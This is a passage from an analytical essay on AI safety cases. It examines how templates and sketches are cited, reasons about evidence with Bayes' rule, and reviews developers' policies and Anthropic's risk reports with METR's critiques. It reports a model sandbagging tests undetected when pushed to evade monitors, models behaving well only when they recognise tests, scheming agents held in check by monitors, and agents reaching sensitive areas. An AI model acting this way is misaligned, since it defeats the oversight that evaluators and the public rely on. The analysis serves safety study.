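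Anthropic's leading models are in the same position. The company's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, and says its cyber capabilities were the strongest of any model the company had released. For the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to all users.

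Some models fall between the two. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as "High" and not "Critical". ConductAtlas' archive entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the Google model reached the company's cyber alert threshold but not its critical level. A company could still argue that such a model cannot do the most dangerous things, but that claim is much weaker than the one in the template, and safeguards would still be needed.

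Developers also still use inability arguments outside cybersecurity. For example, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

Sandbagging has become a more serious problem for arguments of this kind. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers push Astra to evade the company's monitors, it can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This does not show that Astra does so without being pushed, but it means that a developer who relies on a capable model's low scores needs stronger evidence that the scores are genuine.

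### How much a template should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure what a document adds to a reader's confidence. The reader starts with the odds that a model is safe and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the model were safe with how probable it would be if the model were unsafe:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if safe) ÷ P(evidence if unsafe)

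The numbers in the rest of this section are invented. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The reader then learns that researchers have published a safety case template. They would have published it whether or not this model was safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence stays at 90%, however good the template is.

Now suppose the model passes a test that 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 unsafe models, 30 pass. A model that passes therefore has an 855 in 885 chance of being safe, or about 96.6%. For a model that fails, the chance is about 39%. The test is informative because its result could have counted against the model, and the template contains no such result.

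Most of the 96.6% comes from the reader's starting probability of 90%. The test adds the other 6.6 percentage points, and the template adds none. Barrett and colleagues point out that a high final probability may depend little on the evidence, so a reviewer should look at how much the evidence changed it.

A template can still help a reader judge the test. Someone who has read the cyber template would know to ask how the developer chose the tasks and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. If the answers showed that 90% of unsafe models would also pass, the same result would raise confidence only from 90% to about 90.5%.

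Publishing a template may show diligence, and diligent companies tend to make safer models. This hardly applies to the cyber template, since none of its authors worked for an AI developer. Where a developer does publish one, it is some evidence about the company, and only indirectly about the model. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 95% of their models are safe, compared with 85% for the others. If 40% of careful developers publish templates and 20% of the others do, a published template raises the chance that the developer is careful from one half to two thirds. The chance that its model is safe rises from 90% to about 91.7%. Even if the reader were certain that the company was careful, that chance would only be 95%, and it would be the same for every model the company made.

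## How sketches and templates have been cited in research, policy and the press

A template contains no result about any model, so whether it misleads anybody depends largely on how other people describe it. For example, "Researchers have worked out how to argue that a model cannot help with cyberattacks" is true of the cyber template, but replacing "worked out how to argue" with "shown" makes the sentence false. Someone skimming a list of references would hardly notice the difference.

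### From method to proof in four steps

People who cite sketches and templates make claims of four different strengths. The table lists each one with the equivalent claim about the couple's stair gate.

| Step | What the writer claims | What would have to exist | The same claim about the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Method | There is a way to argue that an AI system is safe | A sketch, template or set of guidelines | An engineer has worked out how to argue that a gate is safe |
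| 2. Possibility | Someone could write a safety case for a real model | Good reason to think that a developer could supply every missing part | We could make that argument about our gate |
| 3. Existence | Someone has written one | An argument about a named system, with evidence from it | Someone has tested our gate and written up the results |
| 4. Proof | A particular model is safe | A completed safety case with a favourable conclusion that holds up | Our gate is safe |

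A sketch or template is enough for step 1. It gives some support to step 2, because people who have tried to write part of an argument know more about whether the rest is feasible. It gives no support to steps 3 and 4.

One can place a citation on the scale by comparing the original document with what a reader would believe about it from the citing sentence alone. This is a little unfair to writers who explain their meaning on the next page, but many later readers will see only the sentence.

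### A sentence about scheming

The clearest slip in the research literature comes from people who knew the documents well. In the background section of their paper on safeguards, Clymer and colleagues write that researchers "have already begun applying safety-case methods to AI systems". They continue with the words "to demonstrate that, for example, a model does not engage" in scheming or assist in catastrophic cyberattacks, and cite four papers:

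- Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, which leaves the model blank.
- Balesni and colleagues' paper on scheming, whose worked example concerns an invented agent.
- The general paper by Buhl and colleagues, who argue that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and who offer a sketch as an illustration.
- A 2025 sketch by Tomek Korbak and colleagues of a safety case based on AI control.

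None of the four demonstrates anything about a real model. But "to demonstrate" can express either a purpose or a result. "She went to court to prove her innocence" expresses a purpose, and is true whether or not she won. If "to demonstrate" expresses a purpose here, the sentence is close to step 1. If it reports a result, the sentence is at step 3 and partly at step 4, although it names no model and so can't show that a particular product is safe. Even if it expresses a purpose, "applying" the methods "to AI systems" is inaccurate, because the systems were imaginary.

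Scheming is also an odd choice of example. In Balesni and colleagues' scenario, the developer gives up on arguing that its agent cannot scheme and relies mainly on monitors to catch the agent's attacks. A control argument like Korbak's is meant to hold even if the model is trying to do harm. If every invented number in these two arguments were real, they would show only that a scheming model would probably fail to do harm, not whether the model was scheming.

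The slip was probably the result of compression. A background section has a line or two to establish that other people have done related work, and "have proposed ways of arguing that a model would not scheme, if certain evidence existed" is clumsy to fit in. Ignorance is unlikely, because three of the paper's six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to write the cyber template, and in the next sentence the authors say that their own paper "sketches" a safety case about a hypothetical harm. The slip does little damage where it stands, but it could do more if others copy it, since a one-sentence summary of a field with four references attached is convenient to borrow.

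Other researchers have cited the same documents accurately. Feakins and colleagues, who criticise this whole line of work, describe its products in their abstract as "existing, theoretical safety case 'sketches'". They draw on the sketches for their own case study, which covers models that only appear to share their developers' aims and models that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Borrowing a structure like this is a step 1 use.

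Their criticism is less careful in places. They write that in this literature a system is "presented as safe because the developer cannot find issues" with it at deployment. The papers they discuss describe how a developer might present a system, but a reader who missed the word "theoretical" in the abstract could picture a real company and product. This is a much milder case than the sentence about scheming, because "the system" can easily mean any system.

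Feakins and colleagues also report a misreading of the method itself. They say a paper by Bowen and colleagues refers to the UK Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards and states that safety evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". In defence, however, staff have to keep challenging a safety case for as long as the system is in use. Feakins and colleagues think Bowen and colleagues may have picked up the idea from AI papers that concentrate on the moment of release. That is plausible, but Feakins and colleagues have no direct evidence for it, and they allow that the remark may have been about safety engineering in general.

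### AISI's claim about "current systems"

The UK AI Security Institute announced the cyber template on its website in 2024. Near the top of the page, the institute writes that the template "shows that it's possible to write safety cases for current systems" with existing techniques. This is a confident step 2 claim. In the next sentence, it calls the work "a proof of concept" that covers only some of the relevant arguments.

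Towards the end of the announcement, the institute repeats the claim in a weaker form, writing "we believe it's possible" and adding that existing evaluations would supply such a safety case "in part". The later wording is better. Drawing up the structure of an argument shows that the structure makes sense for one kind of risk. It doesn't show whether a developer can get the evidence and answer the objections, and the only sure way to find out is to try. The institute seems to have understood this, because it closes by asking organisations to begin applying such templates to real systems and to get in touch if they do.

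A journalist or official in a hurry would be more likely to quote the first version because it comes earlier, is shorter, and uses the stronger verb "shows" instead of "believe".

The subtitle describes "part of a safety case" for the claim that a system "does not have offensive cyber capabilities". The words "part of" are careful, but the quoted claim is stronger than the template's central claim, which is that a model would not raise a non-expert to the level of a junior professional. A model could have some modest ability to attack computers and still satisfy the template's claim.

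Someone who opens the announcement in December 2026 will naturally take "current systems" to mean the models they use now, but the cyber template's main claim is no longer true of the strongest of those. Further down the page, the institute limits its endorsement to weaker systems, but quoting only the opening claim would leave out both that limit and the date. The page has a note about the institute's 2025 name change but no similar note about the models.

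None of this puts the announcement above step 2. The institute consistently uses the word "template" and never suggests that it has assessed a particular model.

### What policy documents took from the papers

International policy documents have mostly cited this work for a definition. The International AI Safety Report is an assessment of the science that a large group of experts wrote for governments, and the Singapore Consensus is a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety. Feakins and colleagues found that both documents define safety cases by citing two 2024 papers, the framework by Clymer and colleagues and the general paper by Buhl and colleagues. This is an unobjectionable step 1 use.

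Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to this research where they introduce safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. The AI Security Institute adds that Anthropic said the methodology inspired an update to its policy. Neither company cited a sketch as evidence about a model it had already built.

The definition of a safety case changed from one document to the next. The Ministry of Defence's version requires a "body of evidence" and a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Buhl and colleagues keep the structured argument and the evidence but leave out the three adjectives. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues call a safety case a method of presenting safety evidence, and then "a structured rationale" that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm. The AI Security Institute's announcement defines safety cases as "clear, assessable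 arguments" that show a system is safe, without mentioning evidence. By 2025, Clymer and colleagues were calling a safety case "a flexible format" for justifying that a system is safe.

These are all reasonable short descriptions, and the papers go on to discuss evidence at length. But an unfinished document can satisfy the shorter ones more easily. A sketch whose evidence section is empty fails the Ministry's definition, but it is closer to a structured rationale, and a template is a flexible format. Someone who learned the term from one of the later definitions could call a template a safety case and believe they were using the term correctly.

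A suggestion can also gain authority when a policy document cites it. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues briefly recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that a system is too dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. The International AI Safety Report then cited the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The recommendation may still be good, since having somebody argue the other side is a sensible precaution. But a government adviser who read it in an international report could not tell that it began as a short passage in one paper, or that safety engineers had considered the idea before.

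No government is known to have cited a particular sketch or template as proof that a model is safe.

### OpenAI's guidelines in the Chinese press

Some news coverage of OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines made the company's recommendations sound like binding rules, though reporters did not mistake the guidelines for a safety case.

OpenAI titled its post "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" and described the contents as "early guidelines". It also wrote that safety documentation "should be required" before training continues, but did not specify who should require it. That could be OpenAI's own management, a government, or the industry as a whole.

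Bu, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, opens by saying that OpenAI has formally drawn safety "red lines" (安全红线) for frontier training. Bu then states that a company must complete the documentation before starting or continuing a run. In the headline, executives "have" a veto, but the guidelines only recommend that they have one. Bu also expects the framework to raise compliance costs, a term normally used for regulation. However, the article's second paragraph calls the contents "recommendations", so a careful reader could still understand the guidelines correctly.

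The technology news site IT Home (IT之家) was closer to the original in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*. Its headline refers to "guiding principles" and says that senior managers "should" have a veto, and most of the article keeps the word "should". But the first sentence says the principles 要求 (anything from "ask" to "require") companies to submit structured safety arguments before frontier training. The words "companies" and "submit" make OpenAI sound rather like a regulator collecting documents from the industry.

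About an hour and a half later, Yang Liang (杨亮) published almost the same text under the same headline on DoNews, a business and technology site. The only real difference is in the page description, which search engines and link previews can show, where the guiding principles become "new safety rules" (安全新规) with "mandatory submission" (强制提交) of safety arguments. Someone who saw only the preview would get a stronger claim than the one in the article. The two articles probably count as one piece of reporting.

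All three Chinese articles also drop the distinction between the safety documentation OpenAI asks for and the full safety case it treats as an ideal. They use the same expression, roughly "safety argument documents" (安全论证文件), for what a company must produce, so a reader would suppose that OpenAI was already asking for safety cases.

These reports come closest to step 3 on the scale, except that they present a set of enforceable rules as already existing. None of them suggests that any OpenAI model is safe, and the IT Home and DoNews articles both end by reporting that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models earlier that day, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

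### Commentators and a machine-written summary

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that before releasing a model, a lab "may publish a safety case" and invite outside auditors to check its claims. In Tang's account, the lab then includes the assessments in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The wording could mean that AI companies already publish safety cases, or that they might.

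"May" could mean that labs sometimes do this or only that they are free to. If it has the first meaning, the sentence is at step 3. Tang does not cite a sketch in this passage, so the sentence doesn't misread any particular one. Some developers' reports on their actual models could also fairly be called safety cases under a loose definition. But the passage doesn't indicate how rare completed safety cases are.

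Tang's essay may overstate how established safety cases are, but its main point gives readers good reasons not to rely on them too much. Outsiders cannot currently confirm that the system an auditor tested is the one the public is using, or that the record of the tests is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where reproducible builds let people check that the software they have matches the published code.

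Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much more pessimistic about what the field has achieved. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a plan that would require companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. One of Westover's reasons is that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, "even in theory". Westover therefore rejects step 2 altogether for such models.

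This claim and AISI's announcement are mostly about different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. AISI had in mind systems too weak to do serious damage. The claim does conflict with the safeguards paper, in which Clymer and colleagues assume a dangerous assistant and still describe their evaluation method as practical. That conflict is limited to one kind of harm, because their example covers inexperienced people misusing a model, not loss of control of the model. Westover also warns that weak safety cases could become a "stamp of approval". This is a prediction about cases companies might write under a future policy, not a report of anyone misusing an existing sketch.

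Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*, an entry in an online reference work, includes a machine-written summary in a data field called "llmSummary". The summary correctly describes AISI as "publishing templates in 2024" and does not call the templates safety cases. It is more accurate on this point than the human-written sentence about scheming.

The summary keeps the label but also states that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, provides "less than 5% of needed insight" for robust safety cases. That number looks more solid than it can be, since it is hard to see what a percentage of insight would measure. One summary cannot show how language models usually treat these documents.

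### How a caveat disappears

Templates can be mistaken for completed safety cases partly because their boxes contain unqualified statements in the present tense, as the claims in a finished case do. Feakins and colleagues criticise the support given for one such statement in the cyber template, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They make clear that it comes from a framework, but without that context it would look like a verdict on a real product.

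The abstract of the safeguards paper has a similar weakness. Clymer and colleagues first describe an end-to-end argument that safeguards "reduce the risk posed by an AI assistant to low levels", and the word "hypothetical" appears only in the next sentence. Anyone who copies just the earlier sentence into a literature review will omit the most important word, even if they quote it exactly.

Better evidence about what happens when many writers do this comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, published in the BMJ in 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief was that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg gathered the English-language PubMed papers that addressed the belief and mapped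 how they cited each other, which produced a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

He found that the belief had gained authority in several ways that had little to do with new data:

- Authors mostly cited the experiments that supported the belief. Four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the early experimental data, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it shared the other 6%.
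- Reviews and other papers with no relevant data of their own repeated the belief, which multiplied the apparent support.
- Some authors cited a paper that had proposed something as a hypothesis, and described it as an established fact. No experiment came in between.

Greenberg found the same distortions in grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, so they had begun to influence requests for money.

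The last of the three patterns most resembles the sentence about scheming, in which "here is how one might demonstrate this" becomes something like "researchers have begun demonstrating this". However, the belief Greenberg studied passed through long chains of papers, whereas Clymer and colleagues cite the original documents directly and lose the qualification in a single step. Greenberg also chose only one belief, from his own field, so his study shows that citation can create false authority but not how often it does.

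The longer a chain of citations, the more likely it is to lose the caveat that a sketch is not a completed safety case. If each writer relies only on the previous one and keeps the caveat nine times out of ten, the chance that it is still there after five writers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These figures are invented, and a writer who goes back to the original can restore the caveat at any point. No published chain of this length is known for safety case sketches.

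A study of university press releases shows how much the first public description of research can matter. Petroc Sumner and colleagues, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with its journal article and with the resulting news stories, of which there were 668. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article in advising readers, claiming that one thing causes another, or drawing conclusions about humans from research on animals.

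| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases that universities had given to journalists. The study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Press officers and reporters might have been tempted to overstate the same topics independently. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage, which suggests that universities could have toned them down without losing much coverage.

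AISI's announcement played roughly the same role for the cyber template as a press release does for a medical paper. Sumner's team would have compared a phrase like its "shows that it's possible" with the underlying article. No news story is known to have repeated the phrase in a stronger form. For OpenAI's guidelines, the source was vague in one place and modest elsewhere, and news sites added "red lines" and "mandatory". The last column of the table suggests that news stories also add stronger wording of their own, though less often.

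### How often this happens

Nobody has measured how common these errors are. The known examples are one ambiguous sentence in a research paper, one overconfident phrase in an announcement that also qualifies the phrase, and a few news items about guidelines. There are no known examples at step 4 from governments, developers or anyone else.

That absence is weak evidence, because the texts discussed above number about a dozen and are not a random sample. Even if a random sample of twelve citing texts contained none at step 4, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate such a sample would contain no example about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

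Researchers could answer this properly using Greenberg's method. They would collect every document that cites the cyber template, the scheming paper and the other well-known sketches, and have two people independently place each citation on the scale without knowing who wrote it. The number of citing papers is probably still small enough for a few people to do this in several weeks. They would have to include the many accurate citations, since people tend to notice and pass on the bad ones.

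Even a complete count would miss some of the places where an error would matter most. An official who reassures a minister that "there are safety cases for this now" would probably do so in a briefing or meeting, leaving nothing to cite.

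## What developers have published about their actual models

AI developers promise safety cases in their policies, their researchers publish sketches and research plans, and the companies also publish reports about models they have already built. Only those reports contain evidence about a particular model, but all of these documents share much of the same vocabulary and often appear on the same company's website. An official who says "there are safety cases for this now" might be thinking of any one of these documents.

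Anthropic's policy once promised an "affirmative case" for models above a certain level of capability, and Roger Grosse's sketches explored what such arguments might look like. Anthropic dropped the promise before announcing that any model had triggered it. Since 2025, the company has released risk reports on its Claude models. Someone who had read the promise and a sketch could easily think Anthropic had written the promised case.

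### Anthropic's "affirmative case"

Anthropic used the phrase "affirmative case" for two different arguments. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the capability levels that called for stronger safeguards, which is an inability argument. It also required an affirmative case about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This second requirement would apply once a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to identify the most pressing risks and explain how it had reduced them.

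On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy with version 3.0, which dropped the requirement for an affirmative case.

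In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, the phrase appears only in the history of past changes. The nearest equivalent is "a strong argument". Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects to meet this standard itself, but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to doing so. Its own, weaker plan is to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in regular Risk Reports. Roughly, its promise has changed from explaining how it had dealt with the risk to saying how large the risk is.

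Anthropic's reason is that one cautious company cannot make the industry safe. If it paused development to work on safety while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company to "keep risks below acceptable levels" whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic still promises that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors looks hard to meet because several companies are close together at the frontier.

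*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" most directly. In February 2025, it said it would develop a safety case, which it described as "an assessable argument", when a model reached a critical capability level for misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). At that level, the model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions.

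Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the promise. The procedure depends on what the company finds when it tests a model:

- If the model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable and does not write a safety case.
- If the model has reached only a lower "tracked" level, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, again without a safety case.
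- If the model has reached a critical level, staff add a safety case to that assessment. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this also applies before risky internal uses.

The first of these rules relies on an inability argument like the one in the cyber template, but the framework does not require anyone to write the argument up as a safety case. A model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, would not need a safety case for cyber risk.

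Google DeepMind's framework provides for internal review of safety cases but not for their publication. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. It may also share information with other organisations. The company could therefore write a thorough safety case without the public ever learning that it exists.

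OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not use the term "safety case", but OpenAI promises to document "a justification" for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. This is close in substance to a safety case with its defeaters, though how close depends on how much detail OpenAI includes. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, which treat a safety case as an ideal, are a separate document about training.

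### A research plan behind the policy

Google DeepMind's framework cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in footnotes to its list of possible safeguards. Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company published this long paper in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people.

Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, they want developers to identify dangerous capabilities early and keep them away from people who would abuse them. To address misalignment, they propose that developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not check alone. If that failed, monitoring and limits on access would restrict the damage. The paper also briefly outlines how developers could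 combine these measures into safety cases for AGI.

A reader could mistake this plan for a report of results. "Monitoring can limit the harm from a misaligned model" is a reasonable idea to research, but in a report on Gemini it would be a claim about a product, and readers would expect to see how often the monitors had caught something. The footnotes make the mistake easier because they link a policy that governs Gemini to a paper about what might work for future systems. The word "approach" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what a company does or what it hopes to do. No one is known to have cited the paper as proof that a Gemini model is safe.

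Google DeepMind publishes evidence about its actual models in model cards and in reports on how they perform against its Frontier Safety Framework. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers a specific system and gives evidence from it, so it at least partly meets two of the conditions for a completed safety case. But it mainly assesses whether the model has reached a critical capability level. A safety case under the framework would need to show that the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached one.

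### Anthropic's reports against the eight conditions

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to completed safety cases. In its 2025 pilot report, the company argued that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the conclusion would hold for future models within specified limits. A report on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic introduced broader Risk Reports, which cover all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

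Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as of 15 July 2026. The part on misalignment has at least the structure of a safety case, with eight numbered claims, several of which have sub-claims, and a section on limitations.

The table compares the pilot and the August report with the eight conditions.

| Condition | Pilot sabotage report (2025) | Risk Report (August 2026) |
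|---|---|---|
| 1. Names one version of one system, and one use | Mostly: two named models, used inside and outside the company | Mostly: several named models on a fixed date |
| 2. Every claim filled in | Yes, for sabotage | Yes, for three areas of risk |
| 3. Evidence from that system | Largely, with some redactions | In part; some comes from earlier models or experiments |
| 4. States how much risk is acceptable | Rates the risk in words | Rates the risk in words; policy requires weighing it against benefits |
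| 5. Open items closed or knowingly accepted | In part: Anthropic made edits after reviews | In part: lists limitations that remain |
| 6. Independent review | Yes, by METR | In part: METR reviewed two of the three areas |
| 7. Acceptance by a duty holder | Unclear; Anthropic called it practice | Yes: policy requires approval by two executives |
| 8. Upkeep while the system is in use | Limited, though later reports followed | Yes: a new report every three to six months |

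No sketch or template could score this well. The August report narrowly misses some conditions. For example, it covers several models, but Anthropic has to justify grouping similar models.

Acceptance is weaker than it appears in the table. The two executives are Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, receive the decision afterwards. A report needs their approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. This arrangement is not unusual, since a British duty holder also belongs to the organisation that wants to use the equipment, but it depends on someone independent checking the work.

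Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one, but it had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He was nevertheless pleased by how much the company had disclosed.

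In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR was only partly independent because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

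Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review might catch mistakes, but it is not independent, because Anthropic made the reviewer and the assessment is about Claude models. Anthropic warns in its own policy that when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### Which claims rest on evidence about the model

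Staff can test some of the August report's claims on the models themselves. For instance, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Testers can give a model a secret task and count how often monitors catch it. The claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" means that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Experts have to judge this claim because no test of Claude could establish it.

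Some claims combine the two. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that nobody has discovered. It gives four reasons:

- Experience with earlier Claude models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that produced these models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
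- The alignment assessment, in which staff examine how the models behave, makes it unlikely.

Only the last two are about the models in the report. The others may still be good evidence, since a new Claude model has a lot in common with the previous one, but relying on them means assuming that nothing important has changed. Anthropic lists this as a limitation because capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

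Four moderately good pieces of evidence against hidden misalignment can together make it very unlikely if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds that a model has hidden misalignment, and that each piece of evidence is three times as probable if it does not. The odds of misalignment fall to 1 to 3⁴, or 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four pieces have the same flaw, they may be worth no more than one, and the odds then fall only to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

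A shared flaw is plausible because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists as another limitation the possibility that this happens more often than it believes. A misaligned model that behaved well only during tests could mislead its assessors. If earlier models had done the same, experience with them would also be misleading. How much to discount the evidence because of this is a judgement, and careful readers could reach quite different figures.

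Evidence about a safeguard can also fail to match how a company uses it, since even excellent test results give no information about chats the safeguard never screens. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that screen chats, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that these classifiers did not run on chats with contractors for about eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic published its February report during that period.

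Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing something this unflattering. In the same report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, facts that an invented example could not have included.

### What readers cannot see

Much of the evidence in Anthropic's reports is not public. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and lacked enough public benefit to justify publication. METR and an internal review team saw all the removed text, and Anthropic asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes one item that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The current policy requires the company to disclose each redaction and briefly explain it.

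Redactions are normal in safety work, and the public cannot read the full safety case for a warship either. But in industries with established safety cases, an auditor or regulator can usually inspect the full file and require changes. METR, by contrast, can only read what Anthropic gives it and publish an opinion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 report, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

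METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, concluding that it did not adequately support its claim about catastrophic risk. Anthropic relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including a staff survey, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the argument missed the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

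METR wrote the updated review because Anthropic was planning changes to its report. This resembles the continuing dialogue between operator and regulator that Lord Cullen wanted after Piper Alpha, although METR is not a regulator.

### The dispute over how fast research was accelerating

In the autumn, there was a disagreement about the possibility that METR had raised in the spring. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when it observes or expects its models to be improving at double the earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the change. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement would be 81-fold.

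In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it also wrote "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

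In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the report's overall verdict that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and time with researchers, but METR did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

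The benchmark evidence alone gave a figure of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also had informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated these as very loose evidence, which seems wise, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

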